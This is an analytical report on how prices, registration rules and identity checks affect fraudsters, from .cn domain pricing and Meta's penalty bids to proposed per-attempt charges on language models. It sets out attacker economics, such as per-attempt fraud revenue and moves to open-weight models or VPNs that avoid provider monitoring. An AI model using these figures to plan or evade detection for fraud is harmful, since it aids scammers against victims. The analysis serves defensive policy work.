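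ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, funded the study and later published a guide to reading it, *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). According to the guide, the percentages are correlations and would change if the regression included other features. The data also record what a registrar offered, not what the phisher used. In *INFERMAL*, a set of slides on the study, ICANN research director Tajalizadehkhoob adds that the results may not translate into advice for individual registrars. For example, free security certificates are associated with 81% fewer malicious names, even though phishers have good reason to want the certificates.

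The discount and the restrictions are the only features that stand out in both regressions. ICANN also reports that domain names used for phishing cost $4.71 on average, while those registered by honest customers cost $8.62. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that phishers seek low prices and avoid restrictions more than honest customers do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The study measured only a narrow range of takedown speeds, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with the earlier arithmetic on accounts, in which closing an account twice as fast doubles its cost per attempt. It excluded domain names that stayed online for more than a month, and it measured how long the others lasted after they appeared on a blocklist. The average name lasted about an hour, and even at the slowest registrar in one comparison the median was under five hours. Phishers may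 have collected most of their passwords by then. A registrar that never acts could still attract far more phishing than one that acts within an hour.

None of these figures shows whether higher prices make phishers buy fewer domain names or just buy them elsewhere. Suppose phishers buy 1,000 names a month, 800 from a registrar that charges $1 and 200 from one that charges $5. If the cheaper registrar raises its price to $5, each might then sell them 500. The regression would have correctly predicted a large fall at the first registrar, even though phishers still buy 1,000 names. The total might instead fall to 900, but data on where phishers buy names at existing prices can't distinguish the two outcomes.

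The cost of a phishing email suggests that phishers respond to higher domain prices mostly by switching registrars. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an AI-written email costs 8.75 cents, of which one cent is for the domain. If every registrar doubled its prices, the email would cost 9.75 cents, while at their medium payment rate it brings in $1.72. Very few phishers would have to give up. But if only some registrars raised their prices, any phisher using one of them would save money by moving to one that hadn't.

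### When China's registry raised its price

A price change is a better test than a comparison of registrars, provided that someone also tracks the alternatives open to spammers. From 2007, China's registry sold names ending in .cn for one yuan, or 10 to 15 cents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. On 14 December 2009, the registry began requiring paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals and through foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

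Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, studied how spammers responded to the change. They combined three collections of spam with a public blacklist and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000 advertised domain names. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering new .cn names. Much of the drop came before the registry announced the new rules, so some spammers may have known about them in advance.

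By mid-January, spammers were registering as many names under Russia's .ru ending as they had under .cn, and the total volume of spam was unchanged. The following August, .ru accounted for a third of the distinct domains in spam seen by the security company M86, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

Spammers also had a stock of cheap .cn names. According to Liu and colleagues, they kept using these for about six weeks after they stopped buying new ones, then switched to .ru within a week. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* describes a faster change, with the .cn share of spam falling below 20% by 17 December. Liu and colleagues counted distinct names, so both accounts could be true if spammers used many of their old names but sent fewer emails with each. Softpedia also reports that links to free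 web hosting services, which don't require a new domain, became 25% more common in spam within three days.

The price and the paperwork changed together, so it is unclear which of them drove spammers away. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, doubted at the time that the paperwork would matter, because buyers had a week to correct false details and many criminals needed a domain for only a few days. If Spamhaus was right, the price explains most of the move. Liu and colleagues conclude that spammers are sensitive to price, but that a local increase achieves little while domains with another ending are cheap. They think a higher minimum price worldwide would hinder spammers more, though everyone else who buys a domain would also pay for it.

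The harm to other customers of .cn was considerable. CADNA, a group that campaigns against the abuse of domain names, reports that the number of .cn names fell from 13.7 million to just over 6 million in a year. Softpedia cites an estimate by the security company McAfee that about one in four .cn names had some connection to malicious activity. On that estimate, even if all of the roughly 3.4 million connected names disappeared, more than 4 million others did too. Some of those presumably belonged to speculators who had paid one yuan and had no use for the name, so ordinary owners lost fewer than that.

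This experience suggests that ICANN was optimistic in concluding from INFERMAL that restrictions did not appear to deter legitimate customers. The study sampled names that honest customers had registered, so it could not count customers who gave up. Nosyk and colleagues themselves say that restrictions may put honest people off. Restrictions also don't always prevent abuse. ICANN points out that the Danish and Chinese domain endings, .dk and .cn, both require identity checks today, but .dk has little abuse while .cn is again among the most abused.

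Liu and colleagues also studied a registrar that suspended names instead of raising their price. In September 2010, the American registrar eNom agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies identified by the company LegitScript. The researchers knew of 1,223 eNom names that pharmacy spam had advertised that autumn. eNom suspended 825 of them, and the owners of 151 moved them to another registrar. Spammers lose a name when it is suspended, whereas the .cn spammers had kept the names they already owned. But eNom made most of the suspensions on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the names had appeared in spam. Storm's domains had stayed in use for less than six days on average, so many of the suspended names had probably lost most of their value by then. Only 9% of the pharmacy names in the sample were registered with eNom.

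### Charging suspected scammers more for advertising

Meta has charged suspected fraudsters more for ads since 2024. Reuters described the policy from internal documents in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces. Before each ad auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the probability is at least 95%. Likely scammers below that level can stay but have to pay more to win an auction, which Meta calls a penalty bid.

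Meta has not published the formula, but a simplified auction shows how a penalty can work. Two honest advertisers offer $8 and $7 for 1,000 views, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The penalty divides a suspect's bid by 1.5 before it is compared with the others, so a suspect who wins pays 1.5 times the runner-up's bid.

| Suspect's bid | Result without penalty | Result with penalty | Change in Meta's revenue |
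|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | suspect wins and pays $8 | honest advertiser wins and pays $7 | −$1 |
| $15 | suspect wins and pays $8 | suspect wins and pays $12 | +$4 |

The penalty removes the suspect who values the views at $10 and charges the one who values them at $15 an extra $4. If both are fraudsters, the one who remains probably earns more from each victim or deceives more people. Any charge too small to stop the most profitable frauds has the same effect, except that here the platform keeps the money.

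Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the policy aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said testing in the months after it began showed fewer scam reports from users and slightly lower advertising revenue, but Meta gave no figures for either. The fall in revenue is some evidence that the policy did more than collect extra money from scammers, because Meta would have earned more if all the suspicious advertisers had stayed and paid.

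The fall in reports is harder to interpret. Users report only some of the scams they see, and reports from one company's users can't show whether the advertisers moved elsewhere. Fraudsters may not have to leave the platform, because one who loses an ad auction can still post a listing for free. An internal presentation estimated that users encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and marketplace listings, on top of 15 billion scam advertisements.

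The main objection to the policy is that Meta had a financial incentive to keep suspected fraudsters as advertisers. The documents estimate that the ads with the clearest signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta sold space even to advertisers with a 94% probability of fraud. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the reporting, advertisers below the threshold often kept running ads and were only sometimes charged higher fees. In early 2025, according to one document, the team that vetted advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said that this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

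The case of one large advertiser suggests that charging more may do little to deter abuse. Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Reuters does not report how the higher price affected the company's spending. Meta says it later ended the relationship, but does not say when, so it evidently did not consider the higher price enough.

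Even so, the penalty lets honest advertisers who are wrongly suspected keep advertising, at a higher price. If Meta banned everyone with a 60% probability of fraud, four in ten of the banned advertisers would be honest, assuming the estimates are accurate. That is a reasonable argument for a penalty at 60%, but it is weak at 94%, where a ban would remove nearly 16 fraudsters for every honest advertiser. Meta could lower the threshold for a ban and keep the penalty for uncertain cases.

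A separate campaign against fraud by Chinese advertisers suggests that stricter enforcement can achieve more, but only as long as it continues. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary. The quick recovery suggests the people behind the ads had stayed in business, either on other platforms or in some other form.

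Those advertisers could replace a lost account cheaply. A Reuters reporter told three agencies that he wanted to run banned investment ads, and each sold him an account for $30 or less plus a commission. The accounts were protected from immediate removal because they belonged to large Chinese agencies, whose ads Meta normally had a person review first. His ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen enquiries. If he spent $90 on accounts and the $300 he had planned for advertising, each person reached cost about 2 cents and each enquiry about $11, before commission. A fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from a victim could pay far more per enquiry.

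### Checking who the advertisers are

In 2024, Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify the identity of all their advertisers. Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser and calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta complied. Singapore also requires verification.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in these countries by up to 29%, according to a Reuters article published by Carrier Management. But many fraudsters had asked Meta to show their ads in several countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's ad in Taiwan, its software showed the ad more often in the remaining countries. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and its staff noted that the harm moved to those countries too. Unlike the .cn spammers, who had to find a new registrar, these fraudsters didn't have to do anything,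 because Meta's software moved their ads for them.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that stricter rules lowered the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and the rate of ads impersonating somebody by 94% over a year. These reductions are much larger than Meta's 29%, partly because Meta's figure is the peak immediate effect of verification alone. Besides requiring verification, Taiwan built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, set up a website where citizens can report fraud, and fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations.

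The two sets of figures also count different ads. The ministry counted investment scams and impersonation, which were probably also the main targets of its other measures, while Meta counted scam ads in general. If fraudsters in Taiwan switched from fake investments to fake shops, the ministry's figures would have fallen more than Meta's. Neither source covers what would have happened without the new rules, and the ministry had an interest in showing that its policy worked. Still, it is plausible that the full set of measures had a far larger effect than verification alone. In Meta's analysis, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so an identity check leaves many problematic ads for other measures to catch.

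Some fraudsters can also pass the check. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread and that advertisers used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them. These forgeries add to the price of an account, but an advertiser who can run a large campaign from one account spreads that cost over many views.

Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. One supplier quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so the lost business could reach $7.9 billion a year. Most of the expense would therefore come from advertisers who leave or fail the check. Some of that lost revenue is money Meta earns from fraud, which the measure is meant to eliminate, and some would come from honest businesses that don't want the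 trouble. The documents give only the combined total.

The displacement of fraud from Taiwan also means that verifying advertisers everywhere would reduce fraud more than the national tests suggest, because an ad that Meta blocks in every country can't reappear in another. Meta's staff recognised this in their analysis and added that fraud pushed into new countries would probably lead regulators there to demand the same rules. At the time, Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that other tools had more effect.

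Meta has since moved towards wider checks. In November 2026, a Meta official said that half of its advertisers were verified and that it aimed for 90% (Haberler, *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor*, 2026), a level Google had passed by 2025. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission found in a preliminary decision that Meta had done too little against scam ads, and it wants the company to verify who is behind them. The fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover (Markovic, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*, 2026). That is more than the 4.8% of revenue Meta expected to lose from verification, although a fine is not an annual cost. Meta rejects the findings and says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

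If most large platforms verify their advertisers, fraudsters will have fewer places to take their ads. They could still turn to unpaid posts, stolen accounts or forged documents. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded from fraudsters' online discussions that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. The review did not explain why, but the finding is consistent with the idea that some fraud moves to a competitor when one company has strict checks.

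### Phone checks on Google accounts

Phone verification is a closer comparison, since language model providers also use it to make bulk accounts expensive. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier, McCoy and their colleagues (2014) studied the underground trade in Google accounts for ten months. They bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts from criminals and examined a random sample of 300,000 others with Google's help.

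Phone verification is supposed to add at least the cost of a phone number to each account a criminal creates. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues' slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, put the price of phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of ordinary ones. Unverified Yahoo accounts cost $8 per 1,000 at the time, so a hundredfold difference would mean about 80 cents per verified account. But the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40% as sellers began getting free numbers from internet telephone services. The fall lasted until Google began to penalise verifications from the telephone carriers that criminals used most.

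The 30 to 40% rise in black-market prices that Google reported in 2015 may be part of the same episode. If so, much of the rise only reversed an earlier fall. An account whose price drops from $1 to 65 cents and then returns to $1 costs 54% more than at its lowest point, but no more than it did before the drop. The measure may still have achieved a great deal if prices would otherwise have kept falling.

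The price also doesn't show how much abuse there was. If buyers respond strongly to price, they will buy many fewer accounts after such a rise, but the rise makes almost no difference to a spammer who earns $10 from an account that costs $1. In the meantime, buyers could switch to other email services, whose unverified accounts cost less than a cent.

The price does show whether a check is working. A company that regularly buys accounts for its own service will notice if their price suddenly falls, and can then look for the weakness that sellers have found. The purchased accounts may also reveal the weakness, as the free internet phone numbers did here. This method costs little, and the company doesn't have to estimate what attackers earn. However, it shows only whether accounts have become cheaper, not whether they are expensive enough to make attacks unprofitable.

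### How language models differ

In every case where the evidence covers what abusers did next, many of them carried on. The .cn spammers moved to .ru, ads blocked in Taiwan appeared abroad, and sellers of Google accounts found free phone numbers. These moves were cheap because a close substitute was available. A model provider's customers have at least as many substitutes, including open-weight models, which have no equivalent in advertising. If every large advertising platform verified its customers, fraudsters would lose access to much of their audience, but if every model provider did the same, they could still generate text by running a downloaded model on their own hardware.

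AI providers also lack the kind of data these studies used. Researchers could follow spammers from .cn to .ru because phishing domains are public and their registration records list the registrar. A fraudulent message has no similar record of which model wrote it. If a provider raised its account price and saw less suspicious use, it would need victims' reports, or spam collected independently of any provider, to find out whether total fraud had fallen. Even then, the fall might have another cause, since fraud rises and falls for many reasons.

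AI providers are better placed than Meta in one respect, because they have less revenue to lose by shutting out fraudsters. Meta earned billions of dollars a year from scam ads, so strict enforcement threatened a noticeable part of its revenue. A fraudster who has GPT-6 Luna write a million short messages pays OpenAI about $100. At such prices, the lost revenue is unlikely to discourage a provider from closing fraudulent accounts, but it could still be discouraged by the honest customers it might lose through mistakes and tiresome checks.

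The customers who left .cn show why that second loss matters. A provider can limit it by reserving expensive checks for new or suspicious accounts. Meta's records lend some support to starting with new ones. In 2022, the company calculated that seven in ten newly active advertisers were promoting fraud, banned goods or shoddy products. The share among new customers of a language model is surely much lower, because most of them want help with ordinary work. Checks on new accounts at a model provider could therefore fall mostly on honest people.

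## Which misuse of language models a higher cost would stop

A charge on each attempt matters most to attackers who need many attempts for each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each person. Bulk phishing is scalable because, once an attacker has the infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, reporting on Herley's talk about the paper).

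Scalable attacks reach so many people that a targeted attacker can compete only by earning far more per person. Suppose a bulk attacker reaches ten million people and earns an average of a tenth of a cent from each, for a total of $10,000. A targeted attacker with time for only 500 people would need to average $20 from each to earn as much, which is 20,000 times the bulk attacker's average. This is possible only if a few people are worth far more than average and an outsider can tell who they are. Herley argues that wealth and fame are distributed in this way. The targeted attacker ignores everybody else, which helps explain why so many people neglect basic security and come to no harm.

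*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using the name of someone's dog to get into their bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

### When a model supplies the effort

Language models have made the attack in that example cheaper. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, a model researched a person and wrote an email for about four cents, while the research alone took a human 34 minutes, which costs $1.28 at the global average wage. If finding a dog's name took as much work as researching one of those people, finding a million names would cost $40,000 with a model and $1.28 million by hand. If one name in 10,000 opened an account, the attacker would get into 100 accounts. To break even, the attacker would have to take an average of $400 from each account with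 a model, or $12,800 with human researchers.

Herley's distinction still holds, but the line between the two kinds of attack has moved. The cost still rises with the number of targets, but each target now adds cents instead of dollars, so people of ordinary means become worth some individual attention. For example, an attacker might have 1,000 potential targets, of whom 10 would bring in an average of $50 each, 90 would bring in $2 each and 900 would bring in 20 cents each. If the attacker can tell the groups apart, they will approach everyone who would bring in more than the cost of approaching them.

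| Method | Cost per person | People approached | Victims' losses | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human research | $1.28 | 100 | $680 | $552 |
| Model | 4 cents | 1,000 | $860 | $820 |
| Model with a 20-cent charge | 24 cents | 100 | $680 | $656 |

The charge makes the 900 ordinary people unprofitable to approach again, as they were when research took half an hour. It prevents 90% of the approaches but only 21% of the losses, and the attacker still earns more than before the model existed. It also works only if the attacker has no cheap alternative. If an open-weight model did the same job for five cents, the attacker would approach all 1,000 people again.

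The same reasoning applies to other crimes that used to need a skilled person for each victim. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, expect automation to make previously uneconomical targets worth extorting. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, expects small companies to bear some of the heaviest losses from AI-assisted hacking, but mainly because they can't afford good defences.

Some attacks still won't scale even when the text is free, because fraudsters also need accounts and a way to move the money.

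### Predictions for a charge of five cents

To make testable predictions, suppose that every large provider of closed models (those customers can use only through the provider) added five cents to the cost of each attempt. That is about 500 times the current price of a short message from a small model. Open-weight models would still be available for well under a cent per message.

In the table, "continues" means most attackers would carry on as before, "moves" means they would leave these providers and carry on elsewhere, and "stops" means they would give up.

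| Misuse | Revenue per attempt | Number of attempts | Closest substitute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | 0.0008 cents (Storm's pharmacy emails) | hundreds of millions per campaign | one text for everybody | continues, with texts written once |
| Fake reviews | 5 cents (assumed) | limited by accounts on the review site | open-weight model | moves |
| Small marketplace scams | 3.5 to 35 cents ($35 fee from Squire, assumed payment rates) | limited by seller profiles | open-weight model | moves; some beginners stop |
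| Personalised phishing | $0.44 to $5.78 (Heiding and colleagues) | thousands per attacker | open-weight model, then human writers | moves |
| Romance and investment fraud | 28 cents to $12 (reported losses, assumed success rate) | many openers, few long conversations | open-weight model or compound workers | continues |
| Payment fraud against companies | $3 (FBI losses, assumed number of attempts) | fewer, with chosen targets | open-weight model or human writers | continues |

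If bulk spammers earn what Storm did, they can afford to use a model to write templates but not individual emails, and a five-cent charge per template would be too small to notice. This prediction would be wrong if token prices stayed the same and filtering companies still found large volumes of pharmacy spam with every email written from scratch. That could happen if unique emails got past many more filters and so earned more.

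Bulk text messages work in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates USD17 billion worth of Bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone* puts the takings from fake road-toll messages in the United States at $1 billion over three years. Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that the senders bought software with hundreds of templates for fake websites from a vendor called Lighthouse (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Lighthouse's customers used the software for about 200,000 such sites in 20 days. The vendor has to write each template only once, so a charge on the model would add almost nothing to the cost of a text message.

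A fake review earns money only through later sales. If one review in 100 leads to a sale with a $5 profit, each review is worth five cents, the same as the charge. The seller would switch to an open-weight model, since shoppers are unlikely to notice a difference in the writing. These numbers are guesses, but the seller would still switch if each review brought in ten times as much.

The marketplace row assumes that between one buyer in 1,000 and one in 100 pays the $35 fee. At the lower rate, the charge exceeds the revenue, and the fraud stops unless the seller can find another model. Doing so takes some knowledge but no hardware, because some companies rent out access to open-weight models. So probably only a minority of beginners would give up.

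Estimates of what romance and investment fraud earns differ widely. Investment Executive reports Chainalysis's average loss per cryptocurrency scam as $2,764 in 2025, up from $782 the year before. The FBI's averages are much higher, at about $60,000 per complaint involving cryptocurrency (181,565 complaints totaling more than $11 billion) and about $117,000 for cryptocurrency investment fraud alone, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. The Chainalysis figure may count single payments, and one victim can make several. If one approach in 10,000 succeeds, the three averages work out to 28 cents, $6 and $12 per attempt.

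INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) lists business email compromise, or payment fraud against companies, as the type of fraud that police forces reported to it most often. The FBI counted $3 billion in losses from it for 2025. Even if criminals made a billion attempts, each earned $3 on average.

The more an attempt earns, the less willing an attacker should be to use a worse model to avoid the charge. A marketplace fraudster who earns 35 cents per attempt gains by switching to an equally cheap model unless the switch loses more than one victim in seven. The limit is one in 34 at $1.72 per attempt, the middle estimate for phishing, and one in 240 at $12.

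After a charge is introduced, marketplace scams should therefore make up a smaller share of the fraud accounts a provider catches, and investment fraud and payment fraud a larger share. If all kinds of fraud on the service declined equally, open-weight models would probably be good enough for all attackers, and the two rows marked "continues" should be marked "moves". If victims' reports of marketplace scams also fell by half and stayed there, while reports of other fraud did not, the table would have underestimated how many attackers stop.

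### Does AI make fraud 4.5 times as profitable?

A widely repeated figure suggests that fraudsters have far more to lose from higher model prices than these estimates imply. INTERPOL (2026) said in a press release that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The release gives no source, but the assessment itself calls the figure an estimate and cites a Chainalysis article published on 13 January 2026.

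Burns Koven presented the underlying data to the Senate committee the next day. Chainalysis looked for scams whose operators had paid Chinese vendors of AI tools in cryptocurrency. These vendors, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

| | Scams with a visible payment to an AI vendor | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
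| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The 4.5 is the ratio of the two figures in the first row. It compares revenue, not profit, because Chainalysis did not subtract what the operations spent. An operation that takes in 4.5 times as much money with 4.5 times as many workers is larger, but no more profitable per attempt.

The comparison also doesn't separate fraudsters who use AI from those who don't. A group that pays for ChatGPT by card, or uses a free account, is counted among the other scams. All 34 of the recent compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed reported using ChatGPT daily, so the second column probably includes many operations that use AI constantly. More accurately, customers of these particular vendors take in 4.5 times as much as everyone else.

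Large operations may simply be more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose there are 900 small operations that take in $400,000 each and 100 large ones that take in $6 million each. Half of the large ones and 50 of the small ones buy AI tools that add nothing to their revenue. The buyers still average $3.2 million and the rest $711,000, a ratio of 4.5.

Burns Koven's testimony contains evidence of something like this. By the same kind of comparison, scams that buy phishing kits are 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times as effective. Fraudsters who buy kits probably run much bigger operations than those who don't, since a kit surely doesn't multiply one fraudster's income by 688. Bigger operations also make more payments, so Chainalysis has more chances to spot a payment to a known vendor.

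AI could still account for part of the difference. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that the need for trained staff used to limit how many victims a network could handle at once, and that language models removed this limit. This is plausible, and the data fit it in one respect. Dividing daily revenue by daily payments gives about $138 per payment for the AI vendors' customers and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that the vendors' customers receive more payments rather than larger ones. The article also concludes that they convert more of the people they reach, but payment records can't show this because they don't include the people who refused to pay.

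Chainalysis could better test AI's effect on revenue with the dated payment records it already has. It could compare each operation's revenue before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor, alongside the revenue of similar operations that bought later. AI would be the likelier cause if revenue jumped only after the purchase, but if revenue was already climbing, the purchase may have been a result of growth.

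Under either explanation, a provider can expect these groups to pay a few cents more for AI, because the charge is tiny compared with the millions they earn, whether or not they owe those earnings to AI. Losing access to every model would reduce their takings much only if AI is responsible for them.

### Misuse that earns no money

Influence campaigns, harassment and espionage usually bring in no money from the people they target, so there is no *p* × *R* to compare with the cost. A government that wants to discredit a foreign politician can go on paying for as long as it thinks the effort worthwhile. Its budget still limits how much it can do. With a budget *B* and a cost *C* per attempt, it can make *B* / *C* attempts, and a charge *t* reduces that number to

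*B* / (*C* + *t*).

A fixed charge per post reduces a campaign's output less when the campaign already spends more on each post. A campaign with $10,000 that spends ten cents per post can publish 100,000 posts, and a five-cent charge reduces this to about 67,000. If each post costs a dollar because a person checks and publishes it, the same charge reduces the number from 10,000 to about 9,500.

OpenAI's October 2026 report on two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, suggests that influence operations spend most of their effort on work that doesn't involve a language model. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees,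 rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of the published research. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. A higher price would mainly have made those reports slightly more expensive to write.

The Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Even if ChatGPT had written every word, 100 articles of 1,000 words would cost about $7 at the list price of GPT-6 Astra. Charging an extra dollar per article would raise the total to $107, still a negligible amount for a government.

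The number of posts is also a poor measure of influence. NPR reports that OpenAI found false stories placed in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts. A charge that reduced the number of social media posts by a third would therefore affect the less successful method and have almost no effect on stories placed in news outlets. It might even encourage operators to shift more of their budget to those placements.

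Copying is another cheap substitute for generated text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed institute in Israel whose website published research on many subjects. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and most of those posts drew few views. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia. Requiring users to show documents from a supported country would have hindered the operators more than a charge, though a state can obtain foreign documents more easily than most criminals can.

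OpenAI's investigation began with those promotional posts and led to the rest of the operation. If the operators had switched to an open-weight model because of a higher price, they would have saved a little money, and OpenAI might never have discovered the institute.

Some campaigns are so well funded that no realistic price would deter them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing one Chinese police effort against dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". ChatGPT refused to help a person connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Refusing to help such users hinders them more than charging them does, at least until they find a model that will do the task.

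Break-even analysis applies to a contractor who runs a campaign for a client. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that resembled the work of a marketing company. If a client paid such a contractor 50 cents per post and each post cost 40 cents to produce, an added cost of more than 10 cents per post would turn the contractor's profit into a loss. The contractor would then have to switch models or ask for a higher fee, and whether the campaign continued would depend on the client's budget.

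Harassment needs even less money. Somebody who wants to send 50 cruel messages to a former partner would pay $2.50 at five cents each, and the model saves them only a little typing. A daily cap on messages could make it harder to send one victim thousands, but it wouldn't prevent the 50. In espionage, a single email to the right official may be worth years of work to an intelligence service, so neither a price nor a cap is likely to deter one.

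### What threat reports can test

Providers' own reports offer the only direct view of fraud on hosted models. OpenAI's 2026 cases are consistent with the table, though they are limited evidence. The Cambodian scam network and the fake dating agency for Indonesian men were both organised groups that sought sizeable sums from many people, and such attackers should be willing to pay more for a good model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the dating agency combined ordinary ChatGPT use with an automated chatbot, which OpenAI considered unusual. Fraudsters were evidently automating conversations by early 2026, but this wasn't yet the norm among those OpenAI had caught.

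These cases are weak evidence for the table because the fraudsters were paying almost nothing per attempt, and nobody has observed what they would do at five cents. Small marketplace scams are also less likely to appear in public reports than networks with hundreds of victims, even if the small scams are much more common.

The effect of bans is clearer for influence campaigns than for fraud. OpenAI exposed the Stop News operation in October 2024 and was banning its accounts again a year later. By then the operators had started again, as scam centres do after a ban, and were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

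The suppliers of fraudsters' tools have recovered from similar setbacks. Telegram removed some accounts of Huione, a marketplace where scammers bought software and money-laundering services, and the US Treasury cut Huione off from the American financial system. Burns Koven reports that vendors who had used Huione continued on other platforms, largely without interruption.

Threat reports count only the groups a provider has caught. Suppose 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones use a model, and the provider catches 60% of the careless and 5% of the careful. Its report would cover 65 groups, 92% of them careless, and readers might conclude that most fraudsters are careless when half of these were careful. The report would also leave out anyone who had never used the service, including groups that use only open-weight models. When a provider stops seeing a banned group, it can't tell whether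 the group gave up, moved elsewhere or learned to hide.

Even the provider's count of requests can be a poor measure of how many people an operation approached. The network in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. A program like that takes only a few requests to write and can then run for months.

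### Are small charges worth having?

The best argument for small charges and cheap checks is that they discourage the attempts most people encounter. In the example of 1,000 people, a 20-cent charge stopped the attacker from approaching 900 of them. Each stood to lose little on average, but suspicious messages take time to read, and when they are common, honest messages are harder to trust.

Newcomers are also easier to discourage than established groups. INTERPOL's assessment links the appeal of fraud to its low start-up costs, which attract people from a wide range of economic backgrounds. Suppose a beginner has to spend $5 on prepaid credit and 26 cents on a phone number for each account, and loses ten accounts with most of the credit unspent before the first victim pays a $35 fee. The beginner has spent $52.60 to earn $35. Some will give up before they learn to do it better.

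However, most of the money goes to fraudsters who could easily afford the charge. Investment fraud and business email compromise made up $11.6 billion of the $17.7 billion in fraud losses reported to the FBI for 2025, about two thirds. The true share is probably lower, because victims of small frauds complain less often, but it would take a huge number of unreported small frauds to lower it much. If ten million more Americans had each lost $35, total losses would have been only 2% higher.

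A charge could even help people who commit expensive frauds. It could push them to open-weight models, which no provider can monitor, and drive out newcomers who compete for the same victims.

Small charges seem worthwhile when they place almost no burden on honest customers, as with prepaid credit and low starting limits, but they would mostly reduce nuisance misuse and deter beginners. For investment fraud at $12 per attempt, raising charges would drive away honest customers long before it deterred the fraudsters. A provider that finds a group committing this fraud can probably prevent more losses by sending the wallet addresses and account names in the group's messages to the companies that handle the victims' money.
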